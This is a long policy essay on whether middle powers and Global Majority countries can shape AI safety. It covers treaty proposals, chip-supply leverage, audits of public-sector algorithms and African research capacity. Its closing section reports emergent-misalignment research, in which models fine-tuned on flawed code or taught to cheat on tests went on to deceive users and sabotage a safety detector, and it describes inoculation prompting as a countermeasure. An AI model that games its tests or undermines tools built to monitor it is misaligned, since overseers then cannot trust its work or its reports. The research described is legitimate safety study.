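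*The Moonshot* sets out a fallback in which allied democracies build a frontier model together. Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, more than half of it for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them, though he warns that these figures could be far off. Four months earlier he had called it "exceedingly unlikely" that middle powers would develop frontier AI, and he invites sceptics to read the new plan as proof of the difficulty. Others are keener. A memo that Uppsala University (2026) presented in August proposes that mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models, partly because countries that import models have no control over the values foreign developers build into them. A coalition that succeeded would decide for itself how to train and test a frontier model, and its safety researchers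 would work inside a frontier developer.

### Leverage from the chip supply chain

Middle powers already control parts of the industry on which frontier developers depend. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis of the American-led supply-chain initiative, counts more than 50 points in the semiconductor chain where a single region holds over 65 percent of the world market. MIT Center for International Studies' *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* says that the US cannot substantially slow China's technological development without allies that produce memory chips and chip-making equipment, and names Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands as key partners. The article is about controls on China, but American developers also train on chips that need Korean memory and Dutch machines, so the same countries could in principle slow American development too.

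Few countries have this kind of power. Canada has excellent researchers but no equivalent of ASML, and Kenya has neither. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that the right policies vary among countries without the advantages of Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, but that each should tie parts of its industry closely to American AI development.

Leicht has long wanted middle powers to bargain with such assets. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* (January 2025), he argued that as machine intelligence gets cheaper, whatever still limits its use becomes more valuable. An AI system might design a vaccine, but a company still has to manufacture it. Germany's and Japan's factories could therefore be worth as much in a negotiation as Dutch chip machines. He advised countries to negotiate early because their terms would get worse as AI advanced. In exchange,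 he wanted them to get access to models, chips and American protection. A year later, he wrote that using the chip supply chain to halt AI development would be "economically suicidal".

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, he argues that middle powers should first keep as much economic and military strength as they can, partly by insisting on the same commercial access to models as American companies. If Washington refused and Beijing agreed, he sees no reason for them to keep supplying the US with AI chips or supporting it militarily. He thinks they should then use their strength to ensure that any superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, refuses to help the US or China disempower them.

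Davidson's second demand concerns how a frontier developer trains its model, which is the kind of influence Leicht thinks middle powers should stop seeking. The demand would also make expertise more important. Economic power might win a government such a promise, but the promise would be worth little unless researchers could check that the model behaved as promised, including when it was not being tested. Nobody has a reliable method for that yet.

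### The Conjecture and ControlAI proposal

The most ambitious plan for hard leverage comes from a paper that Leicht attributes to Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. He disagrees with it but calls it "admirably honest" about what it would take for middle powers to stop dangerous AI development. The paper is almost certainly *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, whose authors include Gabriel Alfour and Alex Amadori. It argues that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. The usual alternative, which it calls the "Vassal's Wager", is for a country to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower will respect its independence after winning. Leicht's access deals look like a version of that wager with better contract terms.

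Alfour, Amadori and their co-authors propose a treaty that would work without American or Chinese support at the start. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions and then to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, the treaty would recognise a right of self-defence. Leicht describes the plan as a threat to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. The proposal's summary does not mention sabotage, but a right of self-defence against an ally's AI programme is not much milder.

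The suggested rules for checking compliance are those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. This draft too allows forceful action against a country that breaks the ban, with military strikes only as a last resort and subject to review. MIRI's researchers argue that such a treaty need not cover the whole world if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But that coalition would almost certainly have to include the United States, where many of the leading chip designers and cloud companies are based. A group of only middle powers would have less control over the supply chain.

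The Conjecture and ControlAI treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. Until then, no member would have to impose penalties, so none would face retaliation alone. The EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people. To meet the population requirement, the coalition would also need India, or several other populous countries that have had little part in debates about superintelligence.

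### Why members of a coalition might defect

Leicht's main objection is that each member would gain by leaving. Suppose the treaty came into force and the US responded with tariffs and an end to intelligence sharing. A member that left could ask Washington to lift the penalties and restore its access to American models. If the remaining members still stopped superintelligence, the departing member would benefit from that too. Every other member could make the same calculation, and each departure would leave fewer countries to share the burden. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht imagines the US offering the UK large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that the UK would refuse.

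The treaty's design partly addresses this problem. Members would impose penalties together, so that retaliation fell on all of them, and the trade restrictions would make staying outside more costly as the coalition grew. A large coalition might therefore hold together, and each superpower might eventually join to avoid isolation. Reaching that size would be difficult because the US can offer each member much more than a small coalition can.

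When a LessWrong commenter raised the same problem, Amadori called it "a good point" that there had not been time to address in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but said the plan ultimately needed leaders deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expected superintelligence to end its existence as an independent state would be hard to buy off. MIRI's *The Coalition* supports this by noting that the Western Allies and the Soviet Union fought together against Nazi Germany despite their hostility. But that alliance formed after Germany had attacked, while this one would have to act before most people had seen comparable harm.

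Countries that joined Leicht's own plan for a joint frontier model would face the same temptation. He would have them commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, so that a country that left would lose what it had put in. That could work for a shared company, but it works less well for sanctions, because a government can't impose years of trade restrictions in advance and has to keep defending them to its exporters.

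Middle powers also lose leverage by waiting. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a companion paper to the treaty proposal, predicts that they will lose much of their diplomatic influence if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of the economy. According to the treaty proposal, a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence may also accept almost any economic loss to reach it. Leicht agrees that time is short, but he would use the remaining leverage to secure access, which a government can explain to voters more easily than a fight with the US over AI research.

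### Replies from safety advocates

Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he thinks Leicht's essay is largely right. He reports that Nigerian officials tend to see existential risk as someone else's problem, but respond immediately to the fear that AI will displace Nigerian workers and send the profits to San Francisco. His account is one person's experience, but it supports Leicht's view of what persuades governments. It also suggests that the Conjecture and ControlAI treaty will struggle to win support, because it needs populous countries whose leaders fear superintelligence.

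Oladimeji disagrees that advocates must choose between the national interest and global risk. Training officials to understand misuse and failures of oversight can help them protect Nigerians better and contribute more to international negotiations, including those at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The reply is strong where one skill has two uses, but it doesn't remove the conflict Leicht has in mind. A government with one favour to ask of Washington still has to decide whether to ask for safer models or guaranteed access to them.

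Oladimeji also points out that Leicht writes mainly for places like Canada, the EU and the UK, which already have institutions and some economic weight. He doubts that middle powers can stop the race to build more advanced AI, but thinks they can affect how well the world copes with it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) similarly argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they act together. Defending computer networks is easier than restraining a developer, though, because each country gains from better defences even if the others do nothing.

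### Predictions that the events of autumn 2026 can test

Leicht published these essays between January 2025 and June 2026, so Britain's difficulties in getting access to models for testing and the joint declarations by governments later in 2026 can be evidence for or against his view. The table lists his more testable predictions and what would count against each.

| Prediction | When he made it | Evidence against it |
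|---|---|---|
| If EU rules become a real burden, American developers will enlist Washington and the EU will not enforce them | January 2026 | The EU AI Office imposes a costly change on an American developer and upholds it under American pressure |
| Red lines and declarations will not bind American developers unless the US government wants them to | January 2026 | A developer or the US government changes a practice because other governments jointly demanded it |
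| The more prominent AI becomes, the harder it is to regulate American developers from abroad | January 2026 | After a well-known incident, other governments tighten their rules and the developers comply |
| American agencies and companies will get the best models first, and allies later or in limited form | May 2026 | Allied governments and companies get new models at the same time and on the same terms |
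| The US government will use access to models to win concessions in unrelated disputes | May 2026 | It restricts models only for security reasons and asks for nothing in return |
| The US can draw members out of a coalition with separate offers | June 2026 | A member turns down a better offer from Washington and stays |

A declaration would refute him only if it led to a change that the US government had not already planned for its own reasons, since he never denied that governments would sign declarations. A refusal to let British experts test a model would fit his forecast of rationed access, but the reason for the refusal would matter. A company worried about theft might allow the tests once the testers improved their security, whereas a government using access to bargain would want something in return.

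## The view that most countries are left out

Most countries have neither a respected safety institute nor an industry that frontier developers need. Some writers therefore ask which countries have the capacity to study AI, and whose problems that research addresses. They focus mostly on the Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, where most people live.

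Critics object that people from most countries have little say when governments and companies write the rules for AI. They also object that safety institutes study whether a model could help someone build a weapon, while hardly anyone checks whether a welfare algorithm misjudges poor families. Solving one of these problems would not solve the other, since a government could join every international meeting and still find nobody studying what worries its citizens.

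### Who takes part in writing the rules

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) review national strategies, draft laws and international agreements up to mid-2025, but collect no new data. They argue that exclusion reinforces itself. Countries with weak schools and little computing power train few researchers, many of whom leave for better-paid work abroad. Governments then adopt foreign AI systems and foreign rules because they have few people to develop their own. Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access, while the United States has almost half the world's data centres.

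Okolo and Raji's best evidence on rule-making is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. By July 2025 it had 16 signatories, none from the Global Majority. But the convention complicates their objection that poorer countries get to sign agreements only after others have drafted them, because Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate and draft it and had not signed. Domestic politics may explain the delay, but a place in the negotiations evidently does not guarantee a treaty that a government will join.

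Regional bodies have begun to write their own frameworks. The African Union's non-binding 2024 strategy covers environmental damage and the loss of African languages and knowledge, as well as more familiar risks such as bias. In April 2025, 49 of the Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration that came with a proposed $60 billion fund for AI.

Okolo and Raji recommend policy research centres at local universities, fellowships for officials, and regional hubs in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. They also want international forums to rotate their leadership and standards to suit places with poor internet connections. They expect Global Majority governments to pay for much of this, partly through bonds to finance AI research. This is difficult because the governments with the fewest researchers tend to have the least to spend on them.

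### Few audits of AI systems already in use

In July 2026, Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, published *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026). The paper found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade. It found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Yet researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The paper attributes the shortage of audits more to a lack of money than to a lack of skill. It contrasts the number of audits with the 524 firms that sell AI assurance in the UK, but that comparison is loose, because a firm can sell assurance for years without publishing an audit.

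The rest of their evidence comes from Eticas's own work. The most alarming case is a child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country. The system used government records on 3.9 million children to give local offices a monthly list of those it rated most at risk. Its reported accuracy was 0.94, meaning that in 94 of 100 comparisons it ranked a child whom the state later separated from their family above one who was not separated. But at the alert threshold, it missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included no one that age.

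The developers chose to predict separation from the family because the model could predict it best, but the choice was questionable because many abused children never enter a separation programme. Scores were higher for children whose parents had less education and in areas with lower incomes, so the system partly detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cannot say whether the ministry fixed anything.

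They conclude that audits take place only when a funder happens to want one. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350–600 million a year that goes to AI in development projects, and they know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. They ask funders to write that condition into every grant and to agree in advance that the results will be public. Evaluators would judge a system by its effects on people, as part of the checks funders already run, using open tools that work with any supplier's model.

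Eticas would gain business from such a rule, but the suppressed audit is still a good argument for it. Money alone may not be enough, however. Eticas also carried out thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific with GIZ, the German development agency, and the authors take these as proof that evaluation is possible on a modest budget. But their team had already done several hundred audits and assessments. Experienced foreigners did this work with local help, so it does not show that local evaluators would appear as soon as someone offered to pay them.

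Most of these systems are also far from the frontier. The child-welfare system, for example, was a statistical model built for one country. But frontier models are moving into the same public services. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries, which includes credits for Anthropic's models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that these services could depend on one company's model, and that the company would use its own tests to judge whether the model was good enough.

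Their account of the safety institutes needs correcting. They say the Network has eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are in the Global South, and they describe the International AI Safety Report as the Network's first report. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* and UK AI Security Institute (2026) both list the same ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The report is a separate project by scientists led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its interim edition came out in May 2024, six months before the Network began.

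The miscount barely affects their argument. If anything, they are generous in counting Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world. The mistake about the report matters more, because they use its focus on frontier models as evidence of the Network's priorities. The joint tests the Network's members have run in several languages would be fairer evidence. They also exaggerate when they say the institutes study only frontier risks, since Canada's institute funds work on dialect bias. They have a stronger case that none of the institutes is responsible for checking a welfare or hospital system after a government starts using it.

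### The proposal for an African AI safety institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) calls for an institute that would do such work for all of Africa. It sorts the dangers to African countries into the International AI Safety Report's categories of malicious use, malfunction, and wider effects on society. Its examples, such as altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, come from news reports and earlier studies. To find out what governments and others are doing about these dangers, it uses the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries.

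The index found evidence of work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 11 of the 41 African countries it covered. Only Kenya had evidence in all three of the index's categories (government frameworks, government actions and work outside government). Little was needed to count as evidence, since Kenya's framework was a passage in its digital masterplan saying that a future AI strategy should ensure safety. The data end in November 2023, before Kenya joined the Network and before the African Union adopted its strategy. They measure what countries had written or begun by then, which is a poor guide to how many people could test a model.

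The proposed institute would test models built in Africa, study risks in the region, advise governments and argue for African priorities abroad. It would also try to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, which would be hard on a continent with less than 1 percent of the world's supercomputers. Segun and colleagues propose four other measures: a policy approach based on human rights, public education about AI, an annual African Union forum on AI safety, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

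A shared institute makes sense because few African countries could afford their own. It could begin with language tests and local models, which it could work on without an American company's permission. Its independence could be a bigger problem than its budget. Segun and colleagues write that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition, and they describe activists' fears about police facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe. An institute that answered to those governments might find it hardest to investigate the systems that most need investigation.

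### What Kenya has built

Kenya helped found the Network in November 2024 and is its only African member. Its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented it at the first meeting, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Kenya News Agency reports that he called for shared approaches to safety to make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations". But when Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025, Kenya was the only member without a safety institute. A country without testers can raise concerns through an envoy, but it has to rely on what other members choose to test and share.

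Universities and nonprofits do more of the practical work. In July 2026, a centre at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology became a founding member of a UN-supported network for building AI skills, according to the university. The ILINA Program, whose work is closer to frontier safety, trains Africans to research AI risk. Its coordinator is the legal researcher Cecil Abungu, who also co-wrote the proposal for an African institute. *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, its guide for applicants to its fifth junior fellowship, invites projects that turn test results and data on AI's effects in Africa into advice for African policymakers.

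ILINA's finances are modest. Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* is an undated crowdfunding page to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere. The appeal was $79,950 short of its goal, a sum that would pay six fellows. Donations pass through BERI, an American nonprofit. According to the page, ILINA has helped Africans join top fellowships and leading AI governance organisations, but the page gives no numbers and cites no policy changes resulting from the work.

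Other African programmes are smaller or newer. In 2025 volunteers ran an introductory course for 40 people from six East African countries, and 22 finished it, according to Kyalo's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*. The group's appeal for $5,000 had raised nothing a month before it closed. A research fellowship in Cape Town costs about $20,500 per fellow. It had funding for six places, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*.

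The Cape Town fellows work on problems that any developer faces. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a tool for exploring whether AI agents can represent people's views faithfully in a debate, and a test of whether agents share private information when appropriate. African researchers don't all want to specialise in African problems, and a plan that limited them to those problems would also leave them out of frontier research.

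None of this has yet had a documented effect on policy. The University of Cape Town's *Impact & Outcomes* lists influence on policy in at least two African countries, but it is unclear whether this is an achievement or a target.

Foreign money also affects which questions get studied. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, where the African proposal's lead authors work, did funded projects for the Gates Foundation, the Atlantic Council and Meta in its first year. Meta's was a study of AI in Africa, according to the centre's annual report. A centre that depends on project funding has limited freedom to study something no foreign funder has asked about, though this does not make its findings wrong.

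### Audits in India and Latin America

India has far more resources than Kenya. It has its own safety institute, a large body of published safety research and a national AI programme with a budget of roughly $1.25 billion. Yet it is not on the Network's list of members.

Indian researchers have shown that they can test foreign companies' products from outside. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three academic audits that adapted *Gender Shades*, an American method for comparing the errors of face-analysis software across skin tones and sexes. One team tested four commercial face-processing services, and another extended the method to speech recognition. In all three audits, services that did well on Western test data did much worse on Indian faces or voices. Reusing a published method kept the audits' costs low. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not mention any company that improved its product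 as a result.

Government systems were harder to examine. LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments under a rural employment scheme and documented delays and rejections by caste. Amnesty International had the funding and skills to audit a system in the state of Telangana that matches people's records across databases. But it had no right to see the system and could not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

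A case from Buenos Aires shows what such a right can achieve. Two civil society groups, ODIA and CELS, brought a constitutional challenge against the city's facial recognition system, which could legally search only for people on a list of fugitives. In 2022, a court-ordered technical examination found that the system had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. A court accepted the researchers' finding and ruled the system unconstitutional, which would have been unlikely without that finding. But the case concerned a city's police, and no court in Argentina has comparable power over how a company in California trains a model.

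Elsewhere in Latin America, the effects depended more on cooperation. GobLab, a group at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, has worked with public bodies since 2021 to assess more than a dozen of their models, and publishes summaries. In Brazil, Eticas audited Robot Laura, a system that warns hospitals when a patient is getting worse. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its warnings were correct for 67.9 percent of the men but only 39.3 percent of the women. The Inter-American Development Bank paid for the audit and allowed its publication, and Eticas recommended specific changes to the developer.

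Work on catastrophic risks in Latin America is funded separately. Open Philanthropy gave Condor Camp $652,465 for its 2024 summer programme for Brazilian students, about 130 times what the East African volunteers asked for. It also reports recommending $189,000 for mentoring and Spanish-language courses by Carreras con Impacto. Both programmes cover global catastrophic risks in general, so only part of the money supports AI safety. The grants show that a foreign funder wants to recruit Latin Americans into the field, but not what the students did afterwards.

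### Whether trained researchers stay

Training people helps a country less if they leave. Okolo and Raji write that 42 percent of "top-tier AI research" migrates abroad. They presumably mean researchers, because the figure comes from a tracker of AI talent by the think tank MacroPolo. The figure doesn't show how many safety researchers leave Kenya, India or Brazil, because it covers the elite of the whole field worldwide and counts a German who moves to California the same as a Kenyan who does. Finding that out would require following each group of fellows for several years and recording where they live and whose problems they study.

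Individual careers show why counting departures would not be enough either. Abungu coordinates ILINA while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. Jane Munga advised Kenya's technology ministry and now works on Africa at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. She was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026, according to Just Security's *Jane Munga*. Four of the African proposal's 25 authors gave European universities as their affiliations. These people may influence international debates more from abroad than they could from home, though well-known researchers are not a typical sample.

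Someone who joins a frontier developer can have more direct influence. Suppose a Kenyan graduate persuaded her new employer to test its safeguards in Swahili. Millions of people would benefit, and an institute in Nairobi could not have ordered the change. But the company would decide what she worked on and what she could publish, and she could no longer advise the Kenyan government freely. Kenya would also lose more than the company gained. If five of the 22 people who completed the East African course moved abroad, the region would lose almost a quarter of that year's graduates.

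Donors and governments can therefore judge the same result differently. ILINA presents places in top fellowships and leading organisations as a success, which they are for the fellows. If most of those places are in London or California, the programme could please its donors and still leave Kenya with few experts. Keeping people at home is no better if there is no work for them, because they may leave the field. The Cape Town organisers hope to offer a middle course, with a local research centre and mentors from abroad. They also cite strict visa rules elsewhere as a reason to have a local centre.

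### If the risks are global, does location matter?

Segun and colleagues accept that frontier models pose universal risks but argue that the impact will not be equal. They are replying to the argument that frontier risks cross borders, which suggests that it makes little difference where anyone studies them. On that argument, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers in London could discover this as well as testers in Lagos, and a repair would protect both cities, so funders should pay the best researchers wherever they live.

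Their reply is convincing for harms that depend on language, work or public services. A laboratory that tested a model in English would miss these harms. Test sets are scarce or missing for most African languages, so a model can pass every available test and still work badly for people who speak them. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, many of whom would suffer if companies automated the services they now outsource. A landslide warning in Rwanda helps only if someone can get it from a computer to a village.

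This view is less convincing for dangers that lie in the model itself. A test for dangerous knowledge of biology gives much the same result anywhere, and the testers need expensive computers and access to the model more than local knowledge. Foreigners can sometimes detect local harms too. Segun and colleagues cite an attempt to influence Ghana's presidential election with comments written by ChatGPT, but OpenAI reported the attempt and banned the accounts.

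Eticas's record also shows that foreign teams can study local systems well if they have access and local partners. The most important factors are who chooses the questions and who stays to act on the answers after the foreign team leaves. A country does not always need its own institute for that. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* asks the UN to have its scientific panel on AI assess the evidence region by region. This would be much cheaper than an institute in every capital, but the panel would still need people in each region to collect the evidence.

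### Five questions on which the three views disagree

The disagreements between supporters of expertise, Leicht, and critics of exclusion come down to five questions:

1. Does research from outside the leading labs change how developers train their models? Supporters of expertise expect good methods to spread, while Leicht's argument implies that developers will resist the costly ones. Critics of exclusion would also ask whether the changes help people who don't speak English.
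2. Which governments can test a model before its release? Supporters of expertise think a skilled institute can earn access, Leicht expects allies to wait, and critics of exclusion see little chance for a country like Kenya.
3. Do standards and laws turn research into duties for developers? Leicht doubts that foreign governments will enforce the costly ones. Okolo and Raji worry that rules written for Europe will spread to countries whose needs and regulators are different.
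4. Does the Network give its members influence that they would lack alone? Shared tests could make a small institute's work count for more. They could also leave developers free to ignore it, and Kenya to speak for a whole continent.
5. Can governments turn expert advice into joint demands that developers or the superpowers accept? Supporters of expertise hope for a trusted broker, Leicht expects members to defect, and critics of exclusion ask whether the demands would include anything that matters most to poorer countries.

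## Does published research from outside the labs change how models are trained?

One 2025 finding offers a better chance than most to trace outside influence on training. That February, Jan Betley of the American nonprofit Truthful AI and seven co-authors reported that training a language model to write insecure code could make it misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published studies of it, and Anthropic had disclosed that it trains its Claude models with a method meant to contain the effect.

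That sequence looks like influence. The dates and the author lists make it less certain.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Betley's team fine-tuned models, which means training finished models further on a small set of examples. The 6,000 examples were requests for help with Python programming, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The team then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects, such as how to make money quickly. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the misaligned models answered only 47.4 percent of the questions correctly.

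According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was flawed but the user had asked for flawed code for teaching, so flawed code alone could not explain the result.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three explanations. Fine-tuning may strengthen a malicious character the model has already learned to imitate, the model may respond to the intentions the examples imply, or the effect may come from the training process itself.

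### OpenAI's follow-up

OpenAI responded within four months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) credited Betley's team with the discovery, reproduced it and reused 44 of the team's test questions. They also tested eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers on any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make money fast, a version trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

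The OpenAI team then looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct features. They searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the bad training. Ten of these had a strong effect on misalignment, and the strongest was one they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

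Betley's team could not have done this part with GPT-4o. OpenAI lets outsiders pay to fine-tune its models but does not let them see the models' internal activity. Its own staff could also experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

Wang and colleagues also reported that further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, at least on their test questions. They recommended that developers monitor the persona features during training as an early warning, but did not claim that OpenAI already trained its products that way. OpenAI's paper therefore shows that a frontier developer took an outside finding seriously enough to investigate it, which is the second of the four steps from finding to influence.

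### How inoculation prompting works

In October 2025 two teams published a way to prevent such side effects, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did their work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London nonprofit. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, came from a group of American organisations that included Anthropic. The method has four steps:

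1. The developer starts with examples that teach a useful skill and an unwanted habit together.
2. It adds a sentence to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted habit, and leaves the answers as they are.
3. It trains the model on these examples in the usual way.
4. It drops the sentence when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on a harmless problem. They trained a model on simple maths questions with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When each training prompt also told the model that it always spoke Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

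They then tried the method on the insecure code, using the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code, but almost all of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The same sentence worked on two other sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment. In one of them, the model only expressed odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

The researchers suggest that training changes a model more when the examples surprise it, so a malicious answer changes its general behaviour less when the prompt has already announced malice. In an experiment that supports this, they first taught a small model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The sentence "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, but sentences unrelated to the unwanted habit did not work.

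Wichers and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. They trained a small model on programming answers that passed the visible test but failed the others. When the training prompts asked for that kind of cheating, the model later wrote correct programs more often and cheated less. The more an instruction made the model misbehave before training, the better it generally worked as an inoculation.

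Both teams found the method sensitive to wording. In one of Wichers's experiments, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made an instruction much less effective. Tan and colleagues also warned that inoculated models still misbehaved in rare cases. They studied only training on fixed examples, so they could not say whether the method would work in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Frontier developers use reinforcement learning heavily to teach models to program.

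### Anthropic's use of the method

A month later, Anthropic published evidence on reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the experiment. Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to deceive people and cooperate with imaginary criminals. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

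After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming. Telling it during training that cheating was forbidden made its behavior worse, but telling it that cheating was allowed greatly reduced its misconduct other than cheating.

Anthropic says it uses this method on the models it sells. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published that same month, it reports using inoculation prompting "on a significant subset of our coding environments" since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The card cites both October papers and mentions one of the prompts, which encourages the model to get the best score it can on objective grading criteria.

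Inoculation is supposed to keep cheating from spreading to the rest of the model's behaviour, but it does not stop the cheating. On programming tasks that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible, Opus 4.5 cheated 55 percent of the time when nobody had told it not to. Anthropic has continued to use the method. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that the company's risk reports describe it in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, although later work found that it only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

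Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 shows that the company was using the method by May of that year, at least five months before either paper on it came out, so neither publication can have caused the change. An earlier conversation or draft might have, since researchers in this field talk to one another. Tan and colleagues thank Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who co-wrote the other paper, for his comments. But there is no record of an idea passing from London to Anthropic before May.

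Betley's finding is harder to rule out as an influence, because it appeared three months before the release of Claude 4. It may have persuaded Anthropic that a model which learns to cheat could learn worse things at the same time. That would fit Anthropic's stated reason for using the method, which is to keep cheating in training from leading to worse behaviour. But in the system card, Anthropic does not credit Betley's paper for the decision. The case passes the third step, a real change in training. It fails the fourth step for the papers on inoculation, but that step remains open for the discovery of emergent misalignment.

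### Which countries can claim the credit

The table sets out the sequence. The affiliations for Betley's team cover five of its eight members and come from their later papers.

| Date | Event | Where the researchers worked |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Betley's team reports emergent misalignment | Truthful AI and UC Berkeley (US); University College London and Center on Long-Term Risk (UK); Warsaw University of Technology (Poland) |
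| By May 2025 | Anthropic uses inoculation prompting on Claude 4 | Anthropic (US) |
| June 2025 | Wang and colleagues reproduce and extend the finding | OpenAI (US) |
| October 2025 | Tan and colleagues publish on inoculation | Center on Long-Term Risk, University College London and UK AISI (UK); McGill University (Canada) |
| October 2025 | Wichers and colleagues publish on inoculation | Anthropic and its fellowship programme, MATS, Redwood Research and Constellation (US) |
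| November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its study of reward hacking | Team led by Anthropic (US) |
| April 2026 | Dubiński and colleagues test the repairs | Warsaw University of Technology and NASK (Poland); University College London and Center on Long-Term Risk (UK); Truthful AI, UC Berkeley and Constellation (US) |

Britain has the best claim of any country outside the United States, but the British work depended on foreign money and foreign models. Open Philanthropy helped fund Tan's paper, and the main experiments ran on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. If OpenAI withdrew that service, outside researchers would have to use models with public weights, such as Alibaba's. Betley's original examples were also adapted from a dataset made by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and others.

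Researchers from a smaller country can influence an AI developer without giving their country any bargaining power, as in Poland's case. Researchers in Warsaw helped with the first discovery and led the most recent of these studies. Two American companies have paid attention to this line of research, but the Polish government has no more say over Claude or GPT than it had before.

### Outside tests of the labs' repairs

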